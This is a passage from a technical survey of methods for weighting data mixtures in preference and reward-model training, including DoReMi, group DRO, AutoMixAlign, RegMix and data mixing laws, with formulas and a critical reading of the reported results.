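| Model | Before DPO | TuluDPO | UltraMix | Gain over TuluDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.6 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 2.5 |
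| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 2.1 |
| Apertus 8B | 44.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 1.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 1.8 |
| Instella 3B | 43.5 | 45.6 | 46.9 | 1.3 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 34.0 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 1.3 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.6 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 1.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33.3 | 37.6 | 38.7 | 1.1 |

UltraMix beat TuluDPO on all eight models, by an average of about 2.1 points on the four larger models and 1.2 on the four smaller ones. The consistency is encouraging, but Djuhera and colleagues revised the recipe after seeing where it fell short on these same benchmarks. The six models other than Llama and Qwen therefore test whether the result holds on new models but not on new tasks.

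The gain also cannot be credited to the source weights, because UltraMix is mostly a filtered TuluDPO and filtering can help by itself. On HelpSteer3, a separate dataset, keeping only pairs whose labels agreed with the reward model improved the results slightly, but keeping only pairs with a large difference in reward made them worse. The second result seems to conflict with Olmo 3's results on contrast, but Olmo 3's developers created contrast by generating weaker responses, without discarding pairs.

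It is also hard to tell which additions to UltraMix helped. Going from 187,000 to 190,000 pairs raised Llama's average by 0.7 points, which the researchers attribute to the 3,000 added pairs. But according to the published shares, the same step also removed almost 9,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and added almost 12,000 from TuluDPO. These two datasets overlap heavily, so removing duplicates may have swapped pairs between them.

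Less refined mixtures performed less consistently across models. The first version of UltraMix beat TuluDPO on six models but lost to it on SmolLM3 and SmolLM2. The ORPO dataset ranked second among the five original datasets on Llama but last on SmolLM3, where DPO on it made the model worse.

The results suggest that one carefully filtered mixture can be a good default for models from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Djuhera and colleagues did not search for the best mixture for each model, so UltraMix could fall short of it by a tenth of a point or by several points. They also developed the recipe on the 7B and 8B models and then applied it to smaller ones, whereas a proxy search goes from small models to larger ones.

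## DoReMi and its adaptation to preference training

Olmo 3's developers trained about 20 models because each run could test only one mixture. Another approach changes the weights during a single run, giving more weight to whichever source the model currently handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the version that later methods build on, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). They wanted classifiers that work on rare groups as well as on average. With $L_i(\theta)$ as the average loss on source $i$, group DRO solves

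$$\min_\theta \max_{w \in \Delta} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i L_i(\theta).$$

For a fixed model, the inner maximum puts all the weight on the source with the highest loss, so the whole formula minimizes the highest loss of any source.

As in the earlier toy case, the raw loss keeps training focused on the hardest source even when the model cannot improve there. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) therefore subtracts the loss that a baseline model reaches on the same topic. DoReMi (2023) combined the two ideas and also discarded the trained model, keeping only the mixture weights.

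### The DoReMi procedure

DoReMi has six steps.

1. Train a small reference model on default weights.
2. Start training a second model of the same size, the proxy. At each step, draw a batch equally from all sources and compute each source's excess loss $\lambda_i$ over the reference model, token by token, with negative differences set to zero before averaging.
3. Multiply each source's weight by $e^{\eta\lambda_i}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
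4. Smooth the weights by mixing in a small equal share, so that no source drops to zero.
5. Update the proxy on the weighted loss, then return to step 2.
6. At the end, average the weights over all training steps and sample the full-size model's data in those proportions.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$w_i^{(t)} = (1-c)\,\frac{w_i^{(t-1)} e^{\eta \lambda_i}}{\sum_j w_j^{(t-1)} e^{\eta \lambda_j}} + \frac{c}{k}.$$

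Xie and colleagues used $\eta = 1$ and $c = 0.001$ without much tuning. The table shows three sources that start with equal weights. The last column assumes that the excess losses stay the same for ten steps. Both weight columns leave out the smoothing, which changes the weights by less than 0.0001 in the first step.

| Excess loss | Multiplier | Weight after one step | Weight after ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
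| 0.05 | 1.051 | 0.311 | 0.140 |
| 0.20 | 1.221 | 0.362 | 0.629 |
| 0.10 | 1.105 | 0.327 | 0.231 |

A single update changes the weights only slightly, but small differences compound over many updates. In a real run, the second source's excess loss should fall as its weight rises, which slows the shift.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on the Pile, a text collection with 22 domains. With weights from the 280-million-parameter proxy, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 26.6% accuracy on five tasks, mostly question answering, compared with 20.0% for the default weights. It reached the default model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. DoReMi raised the share of one web crawl, Pile-CC, from 11% to 61% and cut the shares of 13 other domains, yet the large model predicted text better than the default model in all 22.

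DoReMi needed a second round on the eight-domain dataset used to train GLaM. The weights from the first round did about as well as equal weights. The second round used a reference model trained on those first-round weights, and its weights performed as well as the ones Google's developers had tuned on downstream tasks.

A larger proxy did not always find better weights for the 8-billion-parameter model:

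| Proxy size | Average accuracy at 8B |
| --- | --- |
| No search (default weights) | 20.0% |
| 70M | 21.1% |
| 150M | 22.5% |
| 280M | 26.6% |
| 1B | 22.4% |

The 280M proxy gave Pile-CC 61% of the weight, while the 1B proxy gave it 12% and put more on another web collection, OpenWebText2. Every mixture DoReMi found beat the default, but the search did not converge on one best mixture. Xie and colleagues suspect the optimizer is the cause. Their 1B proxy performed worse than an ordinary 1B model trained with default weights, possibly because the proxy multiplies losses by the weights while the final model samples data according to them. They left open why weights transfer between model sizes and how far apart the sizes can be.

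Preference training also gives the weights much less time to settle. In the Pile runs, the weights changed quickly at first and stabilized after about 50,000 of 200,000 steps. One pass over 115,000 preference pairs in batches of 256 takes only about 450 steps, so an average over such a run might consist mostly of weights that had not yet stabilized.

### Why noisy labels require a reference loss

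Random label errors put a floor under the loss, as the estimate for SHP illustrated. Suppose that they flip 30% of the labels in one source and 5% in another. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the lowest achievable expected loss is

$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon),$$

which is about 0.61 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for the first source and 0.20 for the second.

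Group DRO on the raw loss handles this case badly. With a step size of 1, the gap of 0.41 multiplies the ratio of the two weights by 1.5 at every step. After ten steps, the noisy source has 98% of the weight, although the model has nothing left to learn from either source. The objective also does not penalize damage to the cleaner source until that source's loss exceeds 0.61, when the model gives the truly better response a probability of only about 55%.

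*Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou et al., 2024) splits the expected loss into three parts. The estimation error is the gap between the current model and the best model of its kind. The approximation error is the gap between that best model and the best possible model of any kind. The Bayes error is the remaining loss, which includes the effect of random label flips and cannot be reduced by training. Subtraction should remove the Bayes error, so that the excess loss contains only the first two parts. In the example, a model that had learned both sources perfectly would then have an excess loss of zero on each, and the weights would stop changing.

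An ablation of DoReMi shows that subtracting the reference model's loss matters for ordinary text too. When Xie and colleagues set the weights by the proxy's raw loss, the resulting 280M model predicted all 22 domains worse than a model trained with the default weights. Although this weighting targets the domains with the highest loss, log-perplexity on the worst domain was 2.66 (lower is better), compared with 2.39 for the default weights and 2.19 for the full method.

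He and colleagues also found a way to estimate excess loss without a reference model. For source $i$ with gradient $g_i$, they use

$$\lambda_i \approx g_i^\top H_i^{-1} g_i,$$

where $H_i$ is a diagonal estimate of the loss's curvature, built from past gradients. The idea is that a source near its optimum has a small gradient, whatever its remaining loss. This saves training any reference models, and the method outperformed earlier weighting rules on multi-task benchmarks with noisy labels. Random flips do make the gradients of small batches larger, however, so the estimate probably still favors noisy sources somewhat.

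### Two ways that subtraction can fail

The argument above assumes that the reference model's loss is close to the lowest achievable without memorization. A reference model that trains on the same noisy pairs for several epochs can get below that loss by memorizing the flipped labels. If it memorizes a share $m$ of the pairs and reaches $H(\varepsilon)$ on the rest, its average loss is $(1-m)H(\varepsilon)$. A perfect model that has memorized nothing then has an apparent excess loss of $mH(\varepsilon)$. With full memorization, the subtraction removes nothing, and the excess loss equals the raw loss.

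The second problem comes from clipping each pair's excess loss at zero before averaging. Suppose the reference model is ideal and the new model's score difference on each pair is half a point too large or too small, equally often. The new model's loss is then lower than the reference model's on some pairs and higher on others. Most of these differences cancel if they are averaged first, but clipping first sets the negative ones to zero, so they can't offset the positive ones. The table gives the apparent excess losses calculated for the two sources above.

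| Situation | 30% flipped | 5% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal reference, perfect new model | 0 | 0 |
| Reference has memorized half the pairs, perfect new model | 0.305 | 0.099 |
| Ideal reference, new model off by half a point, no clipping | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| The same, clipped per pair | 0.118 | 0.027 |

After fifty updates at step size 1, the gap in the last row produces a weight ratio of about 95 to 1 in favor of the noisy source. Without clipping, the ratio is less than 3 to 1. Clipping also makes the problem last longer, because the clipped excess shrinks in proportion to the model's scoring error, while the unclipped excess shrinks in proportion to the square of that error.

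A fairly simple remedy for the memorization problem would be to split each source in half, training one reference model on each half and using each model to score only the other half. The number of updates stays the same, but each reference model is weaker. Clipping a source's average in the weight update, instead of clipping each pair, would remove most of the second distortion. Searches that use a trusted target set avoid both problems, because a noisy source gains weight only if it helps on the target.

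If the new model memorizes its training data, the losses on all sources approach zero and changing the weights has almost no effect. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos in which blond men are rare. Classifiers trained to convergence reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group both with and without group DRO. With early stopping, group DRO raised that accuracy from 25.0% to 88.3%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, group DRO's gain was 0.7 points at convergence and 11.7 with early stopping. On a third dataset, the gain was 17 points at convergence and much larger with early stopping.

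### How AutoMixAlign adapts the method

AutoMixAlign brings worst-case excess loss to DPO. Corrado and colleagues first train one specialist per source with ordinary DPO and record its loss on every pair. They then want a single model, the generalist, whose average loss on each source is no higher than that source's specialist's. With $\theta_i$ as the specialist for source $i$, they minimize the largest shortfall:

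$$\min_\theta \max_i \; \max\left\{\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{z \in D_i} \big[\ell(z;\theta) - \ell(z;\theta_i)\big],\; 0\right\}$$

Small batches give biased gradients for this formula, because clipping a noisy average is not the same as clipping the true one. So Corrado and colleagues move the clipping inside the sum, which can only raise the value, and write the maximum over sources as a maximum over weights:

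$$\min_\theta \max_{w \in \Delta} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{z \in D_i} \max\big\{\ell(z;\theta) - \ell(z;\theta_i),\, 0\big\}$$

DoReMi clips only when it updates the weights. AutoMixAlign also trains the model on the clipped loss, so a pair stops contributing to the gradient once the generalist matches the specialist on it. This acts as early stopping for individual pairs, but the stopping point depends on the specialist. If the specialist has not memorized a flipped label, its loss on that pair is high and the generalist soon stops fitting the pair; otherwise, the generalist continues to train on it. Corrado and colleagues train their specialists for three epochs and subtract the specialists' losses on those same training pairs, so some memorization is likely, although their learning rate is low.

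AutoMixAlign has two versions. AMA-R, the one that adjusts the loss, uses the same exponential weight update as DoReMi but with much stronger smoothing ($c = 0.1$). With three sources, this guarantees each at least 3.3% of the weight.

The version that adjusts the sampling, AMA-S, takes its update from EXP3, an algorithm for gambling problems in which a player sees only the payoff of the option just chosen. EXP3 divides each observed payoff by the probability of choosing that option, to make up for options it tries rarely. AMA-S likewise divides a source's excess loss by its weight before smoothing, $q_i$:

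$$q_i \leftarrow \frac{q_i \exp(\lambda_i/q_i)}{\sum_j q_j \exp(\lambda_j/q_j)}$$

For the three sources in the first example, one such step gives 0.268, 0.420 and 0.311, a bigger move than DoReMi's. The division also changes where the weights end up. If every batch contains pairs from every source and the excess losses stay constant, the weights stop changing when $\lambda_i/q_i$ is the same for all sources. They are then proportional to the excess losses, at 0.143, 0.571 and 0.286. AMA-R would instead keep moving weight to the second source until the smoothing stopped it. In this situation, AMA-S favors the source with the largest excess loss less strongly than the worst-case objective suggests.

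The paper proves that AMA-S converges, but under assumptions that differ greatly from the experimental setup. The theorem omits the specialists and uses the plain loss. It requires every loss to be at most 1, but the DPO loss exceeds 1 when a model scores the rejected response 0.54 points above the preferred one. It also assumes a learner with low regret, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The paper shows this for a linear model with squared loss, but nobody has shown it for a large neural network. The proof averages the learned weights equally with uniform weights and uses a step size of $1/(4k)$, whereas the experiments give the uniform weights only a tenth of the mix and use a step size of 1.

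One step of the proof also requires about 470,000 updates, or 120 million pairs at the paper's batch size, for an error of 0.1 with three sources and 95% confidence. The theorem gives reason to expect the update rule to behave sensibly, but little indication of how well it works in a run of ordinary length.

### Results on Zephyr 7B

Corrado and colleagues tested three combinations of sources on Zephyr 7B, a language model that had not yet had preference training. Setup 1 combined Chatbot Arena (votes by chatbot users) with CodeUltraFeedback (comparisons of code). Setup 2 combined UltraFeedback with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Setup 3 added PKU-SafeRLHF to setup 1. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, MBPP and HumanEval test coding, and ToxiGen measures the share of non-toxic answers. The starting model and the specialists had the following scores, all in percentages.

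| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MBPP | HumanEval | ToxiGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 35.30 | 8.64 | 49.90 | 50.46 | 51.60 |
| Chatbot Arena specialist | 43.44 | 16.05 | 44.60 | 50.61 | 69.77 |
| CodeUltraFeedback specialist | 35.86 | 9.93 | 52.16 | 57.32 | 76.31 |
| UltraFeedback specialist | 42.51 | 17.59 | | | 36.10 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF specialist | 29.02 | 6.66 | 48.56 | 50.61 | 100.00 |

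The next table compares AutoMixAlign with pooling, equal sampling and averaging, which takes the mean of the specialists' parameters with no further training.

| Setup and method | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MBPP | HumanEval | ToxiGen | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, pooling | 39.74 | 15.23 | 37.77 | 47.82 | | 35.14 |
| 1, equal sampling | 42.51 | 11.20 | 36.33 | 51.83 | | 35.47 |
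| 1, averaging | 42.14 | 11.51 | 48.56 | 55.49 | | 39.43 |
| 1, AMA-R | 42.51 | 18.15 | 51.44 | 54.88 | | 41.75 |
| 1, AMA-S | 43.44 | 15.61 | 51.08 | 50.61 | | 40.19 |
| 2, pooling | 41.22 | 6.90 | | | 99.99 | 49.37 |
| 2, equal sampling | 44.18 | 15.51 | | | 99.93 | 53.21 |
| 2, averaging | 39.37 | 12.21 | | | 99.96 | 50.51 |
| 2, AMA-R | 44.55 | 16.21 | | | 99.74 | 53.50 |
| 2, AMA-S | 44.55 | 16.88 | | | 99.99 | 53.81 |
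| 3, pooling | 38.63 | 11.32 | 50.00 | 54.88 | 99.91 | 50.95 |
| 3, equal sampling | 47.50 | 11.78 | 27.70 | 37.80 | 99.99 | 44.96 |
| 3, averaging | 42.70 | 12.28 | 52.16 | 53.66 | 96.70 | 51.50 |
| 3, AMA-R | 48.43 | 17.77 | 54.32 | 55.49 | 95.91 | 54.38 |
| 3, AMA-S | 43.62 | 13.04 | 55.76 | 53.66 | 99.80 | 53.18 |

Both versions of AutoMixAlign have a higher average than all three alternatives in every setup. The paper's introduction gives the improvement as up to 9.42%, which is the difference in percentage points between AMA-R and equal sampling in setup 3 (54.38 against 44.96). This is by far the most favorable comparison with equal sampling. The better version of AutoMixAlign beats the better of the two simple mixtures by 6.28 points in setup 1, 0.60 in setup 2 and 3.43 in setup 3. The better simple mixture is equal sampling in setup 2, where AMA-S beats pooling by 4.44 points, and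 pooling in setup 3.

Nearly all of the 9.42 points come from coding. Equal sampling scored 27.70 on MBPP, 22 points below the starting model, and the two coding tests account for 8.86 points of the difference in the average. Corrado and colleagues' ablations suggest that this was overfitting to the coding source. They tried several variants in setup 3:

| Variant | Average with AMA-R | Average with AMA-S |
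| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 54.38 | 53.18 |
| Fixed weights, averaged over an adaptive run | 54.09 | 50.70 |
| Fixed equal weights, clipped loss | 52.61 | 52.05 |
| Adaptive weights, unclipped loss | 52.61 | 51.42 |

Equal weights with the clipped loss score 7 to 8 points more than equal sampling with the ordinary DPO loss. Adaptive weights without clipping gain a similar 6.5 to 7.7 points. Either change alone produces most of the 9.42-point difference, so it cannot all be credited to adaptive weights. Once the loss is clipped, adapting the weights adds 1.8 points with AMA-R and 1.1 with AMA-S.

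Even these gains are uncertain, because the researchers evaluated only one model per method. The ablation provides a rough measure of the noise. With fixed equal weights, AMA-R and AMA-S are almost the same procedure, since both draw equally from the sources and count them equally, yet their averages differ by 0.56 points and their AlpacaEval scores by 4.2. The 0.60-point advantage over equal sampling in setup 2 could easily be noise too.

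The second row of the ablation table matters most for a search on proxy models, because such a search has to produce fixed weights. In that row, the weights are averaged over a run and the model is trained again with the averages, as in DoReMi. This lost only 0.29 points with AMA-R, but with AMA-S it lost 2.48 and ended slightly below pooling. Corrado and colleagues conclude that adaptive weighting is critical. The AMA-R result doesn't strongly support that conclusion, and two runs are too few to settle the question.

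Averaging parameters is also more competitive than the main results suggest. In setup 1, giving the Chatbot Arena specialist three quarters of the weight raised the merged model's average score to 40.43, slightly above AMA-S. But in setups 2 and 3, no merging ratio the researchers tried came close to AutoMixAlign.

AutoMixAlign takes about twice as much training as one DPO run, regardless of the number of sources, because the specialists together go through all the data once per epoch and so does the generalist. The specialists can train in parallel.

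DoReMi saves compute by searching on a small model, but AutoMixAlign uses 7-billion-parameter models for both the specialists and the generalist, so its experiments do not test whether weights transfer to a larger model. Corrado and colleagues suggest that smaller specialists could provide the reference losses with less compute. With clipping, though, the generalist would stop learning from a pair as soon as it matched the small specialist, which might limit its performance. Corrado and colleagues leave ordinary reward models to future work, but this extension would be easy because the objective requires only a loss for each pair.

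### Groups of people and unnamed groups

The sources in a worst-case method can also be groups of people. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the worst DPO loss over such groups:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{z \in D_g} \ell_{\text{DPO}}(z;\theta)$$

The method adds the group's name or description to each prompt, so the model can learn different preferences for different groups. Its acronym, GRPO, is also used for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.

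The weight update is again exponential. Each step draws a preference pair from the pooled data and raises its group's weight according to the pair's loss, which is scaled up for small groups. Ramesh and colleagues prove convergence for convex losses, which includes the case where only a language model's last layer is trained.

The test on real opinions used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The most popular answer in a country became the preferred response, and a random other answer became the rejected one. Gemma 2B was trained with a squared loss in place of the DPO loss. Over five random seeds, robust training had a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary training on the country with the worst results. It gave more weight to two countries where the model was less accurate from the start.

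Group Robust Preference Optimization does not subtract a reference loss, so in principle it has the noise problem described above. A country whose people disagree among themselves would have a high loss under any model and attract weight that does not help it. The survey test largely avoids this because it reduces each country's responses to the most popular answer. A developer may also have reason to use the raw loss if they want every group to reach the same level of service, even if one group's preferences are harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues note that their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that a worst-case objective can lower average performance.

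Other robust methods don't need named groups. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) trains a Bradley–Terry reward model against the worst reweighting of each batch, allowing a share $\rho$ of the total weight to move between pairs. The researchers trained Gemma 2B on 400,000 pairs and tested it on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench.

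| $\rho$ | RewardBench average | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 8.7 |

The best gain is 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors, although accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%. The collapse at higher values of $\rho$ is what we would expect from label noise. The worst-case reweighting takes weight from the pairs with the lowest loss and gives it all to the pair with the highest, so with $\rho = 0.4$ a single pair receives at least 40% of the batch's weight. If a trained model is badly wrong on a pair, that pair is quite likely to be mislabeled. Mandal and colleagues instead attribute the drop to requiring robustness to too wide a range of shifts.

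*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines worst-case group weights with two other safeguards for DPO. One perturbs the internal representation of each prompt. The other allows for a share $\rho$ of flipped labels by penalizing large score differences, which gives the difference a finite target of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or 2.94 for 5% flips and 0.85 for 30%. Ordinary DPO has no finite target for a single pair and keeps pushing its two scores apart. The same penalty might make AutoMixAlign's specialists less prone to memorizing noise, but nobody seems to have tried it.

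They also tested group weighting by itself, in a form that reduces to Group Robust Preference Optimization. They trained models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and measured worst-group accuracy under five test conditions. Group weighting changed this accuracy by −0.5 to +1.3 points relative to plain DPO, averaging about +0.3. When the balance of groups changed at test time, perturbing the prompts raised the smaller model's worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points, compared with 0.6 for group weighting.

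## What RegMix and data mixing laws would need for reward models

DoReMi and AutoMixAlign adjust the mixture weights while a model trains. RegMix and the data mixing laws, which also come from pretraining, instead use many small training runs, each with fixed mixture weights. They fit a function that predicts a run's loss from its mixture weights, then look for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Three searches of the preprint literature in December 2026 found no such function fitted to reward models. One may exist, but the nearest published work covers DPO and other fine-tuning.

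### How RegMix works

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, worked with 17 domains of the Pile. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Draw 512 random mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over nonnegative weights that sum to one. Center it on the domains' natural shares.
2. Train a proxy model with one million parameters on one billion tokens of each mixture.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the loss on a target, here the web crawl Pile-CC, from the 17 weights.
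4. Predict the loss for a large number of new mixtures. A million predictions take less than ten seconds on a CPU.
5. Average the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and train the full-size model on the result.

All 512 proxies together took about 2% of the compute of one full-size run, which trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. To test the predictions, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models of that size on other mixtures. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.97 for a regression with decision trees (LightGBM) and 0.88 for a linear regression. Adding proxies helped more than training them for longer. Training 512 proxies on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than training 128 on 0.8 billion each.

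The linear version of RegMix favors mixtures that give one source all the weight, because a linear function on the simplex always has its minimum at a corner. Averaging the top 100 candidates reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The bias would matter a lot for preference data, because in Anthropic's sweep the corners were the mixtures where reward models did worse than chance on the missing source.

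RegMix's random mixtures would also need to change. Liu and colleagues vary how tightly the Dirichlet distribution clusters around the natural shares, so that the trial mixtures include extremes. For a source with a natural share of 10%, the standard deviation of its weight ranges from about 12 to 29 percentage points. With preference data, many of these mixtures would nearly leave out a useful source, and the regression would mostly capture the harm from doing so. Trial mixtures with a minimum share for every source would be more informative.

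A search also needs a target that differs from the training data. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) compared RegMix with uniform weights on seven text domains where the target closely matched the training data. Average perplexity was 19.80 with RegMix and 19.71 with uniform weights (lower is better), a difference within the noise of five runs. A search might likewise gain little if its target set is made of held-out preference pairs from the training sources.

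### The exponential law

Data mixing laws replace the general-purpose regression with a specific formula, which has fewer numbers to fit. Ye, Liu and colleagues proposed an exponential one in *Data Mixing Laws* (2024). In the notation used here, the loss on target $i$ is

$$L_i(w) = c_i + b_i \exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{k} A_{ij} w_j\Big)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of source $j$ and $k$ is the number of sources. The constant $c_i$ is the part of the loss that no mixture removes, $b_i$ sets the size of the rest, and $A_{ij}$ measures how strongly source $j$ lowers the loss on target $i$. A negative $A_{ij}$ means that the source raises it. *Aioli* (2024) fitted this formula to full training runs in six pretraining settings, where it explained 99% of the variation in loss on average.

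Each target has $k+2$ coefficients. One of them is redundant, because the weights sum to one and adding a constant to every $A_{ij}$ has the same effect as rescaling $b_i$. With ten sources, each target therefore has 11 free coefficients. *BiMix* (2024) estimates that fitting the law takes tens of mixtures.

If the target set has only one overall loss, the formula again puts all the weight on one source. With $b_i$ positive, the loss is lowest where $\sum_j A_{ij} w_j$ is highest, which is at a corner, even if the second-best source is almost as useful as the best. The solution is to divide the target set into parts, such as chat, safety and code, fit a separate law for each part and minimize the average loss. The parts then have their lowest losses at different corners, and the best mixture can lie between them. *Olmix* does this for pretraining with one law per task.

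### Adding model size and data volume

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the weights into an ordinary scaling law:

$$L(N, D, w) = E + \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} C_i w_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of model parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is a constant floor. $C_i$ measures how useful source $i$ is for the target, and $\gamma_i$ how its benefit changes as its weight grows. $A$ and $\alpha$ describe the gain from a larger model, and $B$ and $\beta$ the gain from more data. Everything except $N$, $D$ and $w$ is fitted, so there are $5+2k$ constants to fit.

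In this additive law, the best weights are the same for every model size and data volume. A joint law drops this assumption by letting the mixture change the last two terms. It replaces $A$ and $B$ with

$$A^w = \Big(\sum_i C_i^A w_i\Big)^{\gamma^A}, \qquad B^w = \Big(\sum_i C_i^B w_i\Big)^{\gamma^B}$$

where $C_i^A$ and $C_i^B$ set how source $i$ affects the gains from size and data, and $\gamma^A$ and $\gamma^B$ are exponents. This raises the count to $5+4k$, or 45 numbers for ten sources.

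Shukor and colleagues fitted the laws on language models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion. The additive law's average error ranged from 0.3% to 4.5% of the loss, depending on the text domain. In separate tests, about 10 mixtures were enough to fit the laws for three or four domains, and about 20 for six or eight. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with mixture weights chosen to minimize loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality instruction dataset. It scored 37% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 30% for uniform weights and 25% for the dataset's own proportions.

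This formula suits preference data better than the exponential one, because it can have an interior optimum with a single target. Suppose there are two sources, both exponents are 0.5, and $C_1$ is twice $C_2$. The loss is lowest where

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \Big(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\Big)^{1/(1-\gamma)} = 2^2 = 4$$

so the best mixture is 80/20. With exponents below one, the law is also steep where a source's share is near zero and flatter elsewhere, much like the curves for Anthropic's large reward models.

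$N$ and $D$ are harder to carry over. Parameter count alone doesn't describe a reward model's starting point, because a recent small language model may be better than an older one with more parameters. $D$ could count preference pairs, but the law assumes every source can keep supplying new data. Shukor and colleagues call this unrealistic for scarce data, and most preference sources are scarce. It is probably sensible to start with one model size and one number of pairs, because the terms in $N$ and $D$ then merge with $E$, leaving $2k+1$ numbers to fit, or 21 for ten sources.

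### The closest case: a DPO mixture at Thomson Reuters

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that Thomson Reuters built from open models for legal, tax and news work. The team searched for the weights of a DPO mixture, which makes this the closest application to reward modeling. They used a Gaussian process instead of a fixed formula. This statistical model predicts the score of an untried mixture and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) had tested a similar search for pretraining, using a simulator built from 472 training runs.

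The Thomson search had three phases. The developers first trained a smaller model on random mixtures around a hand-set one. They then used the Gaussian process to choose further mixtures and the model size for each run, either small or full-size, by balancing expected quality and uncertainty against compute. The last runs all used the full-size model.

The final mixture scored 0.70 on the objective, compared with 0.20 for the hand-tuned mixture. This increase can't be read as a percentage improvement, because the objective is a geometric mean of standardized scores, shifted to keep them positive. The final mixture also had the highest ordinary average, including on tasks that the search did not use. Small-model runs alone would not have been enough, because according to Chen and colleagues, the best mixture on the small model would have done worse on the full-size model than the hand-tuned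 one.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, fitted a law for training on example answers. They predict the loss on source $i$ as

$$L_i \approx C_i\big(n_i + \kappa_i (n-n_i)^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens from source $i$ and $n$ the total. The term with $\kappa_i$ and $\alpha_i$ converts data from the other sources into an equivalent amount of data from source $i$. $C_i$ and $\beta_i$ set how fast the loss falls, and $E_i$ is its floor.

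To fit the formula, Li and colleagues first train one model on equal amounts of every source. For each source, they then train four more models with a third, half, twice and three times as much of that source, leaving the rest unchanged, so three sources require 13 runs. They save compute by using less data rather than a smaller model. The base run used 660,000 tokens from each source, while the final budgets went up to 200 million tokens in total. With four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the predicted weights gave a perplexity only 0.66% above that of the best of 21 mixtures from a grid search.

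The fit is less secure than this result suggests, because each source has five parameters and only five observations. The runs for a source also keep the amount of other data fixed, so they determine the value of $\kappa_i(n-n_i)^{\alpha_i}$ but not $\kappa_i$ and $\alpha_i$ separately. The value of $\alpha_i$ matters when extrapolating the formula to a hundred times more data.

When Li and colleagues reweighted the Tulu 3 fine-tuning collection, average benchmark scores rose by 0.3 points on an 8B model, 3.6 on a 32B model and 2.7 on a 70B model. Giving each source an equal share, which requires no search, did about as well on the two larger models. Equal shares by number of examples scored 0.5 points higher than the fitted weights at 32B, and equal shares by tokens scored 0.2 points lower at 70B. Compared with the original weights, the fitted weights lowered scores on the instruction-following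 test IFEval by 6 points on the 8B model and 14 on the 70B model, possibly because the new mixture repeated a small source many times.

Like reward modeling, this study starts from pretrained models and uses small datasets. But its formula treats other sources as a weaker form of the same data, and it has no natural way to describe sources that contradict each other, as Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data did.

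### DaMo and MoDoMoDo

In *DaMo*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) predict benchmark scores instead of loss. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model for text and images on 250 random mixtures of 12 datasets and took four checkpoints from each run. They then trained a small neural network to predict ten benchmark scores from the mixture weights and the number of training steps. Most of the tests were tasks for a phone assistant.

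Shi and colleagues defined a mixture by how many of the 16 places in a batch each dataset fills. This gives about 13 million mixtures, few enough to predict the scores for all of them. The best one averaged 68.1 across the tests, compared with 65.1 for the exponential law, 63.2 for natural shares and 59.2 for equal shares.

The search took 4,225 GPU hours. In cross-validation, the network explained 58% of the variation in scores with 50 runs and 81% with 250. These figures may be too high, because if Shi and colleagues split the data by checkpoint rather than by run, the network was often tested on runs that were partly in its training data.

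The mixture did not always carry over to other models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it scored 67.8, below the 68.5 for equal shares. Correcting the predictions with 20 extra runs on that model raised the score to 69.1.

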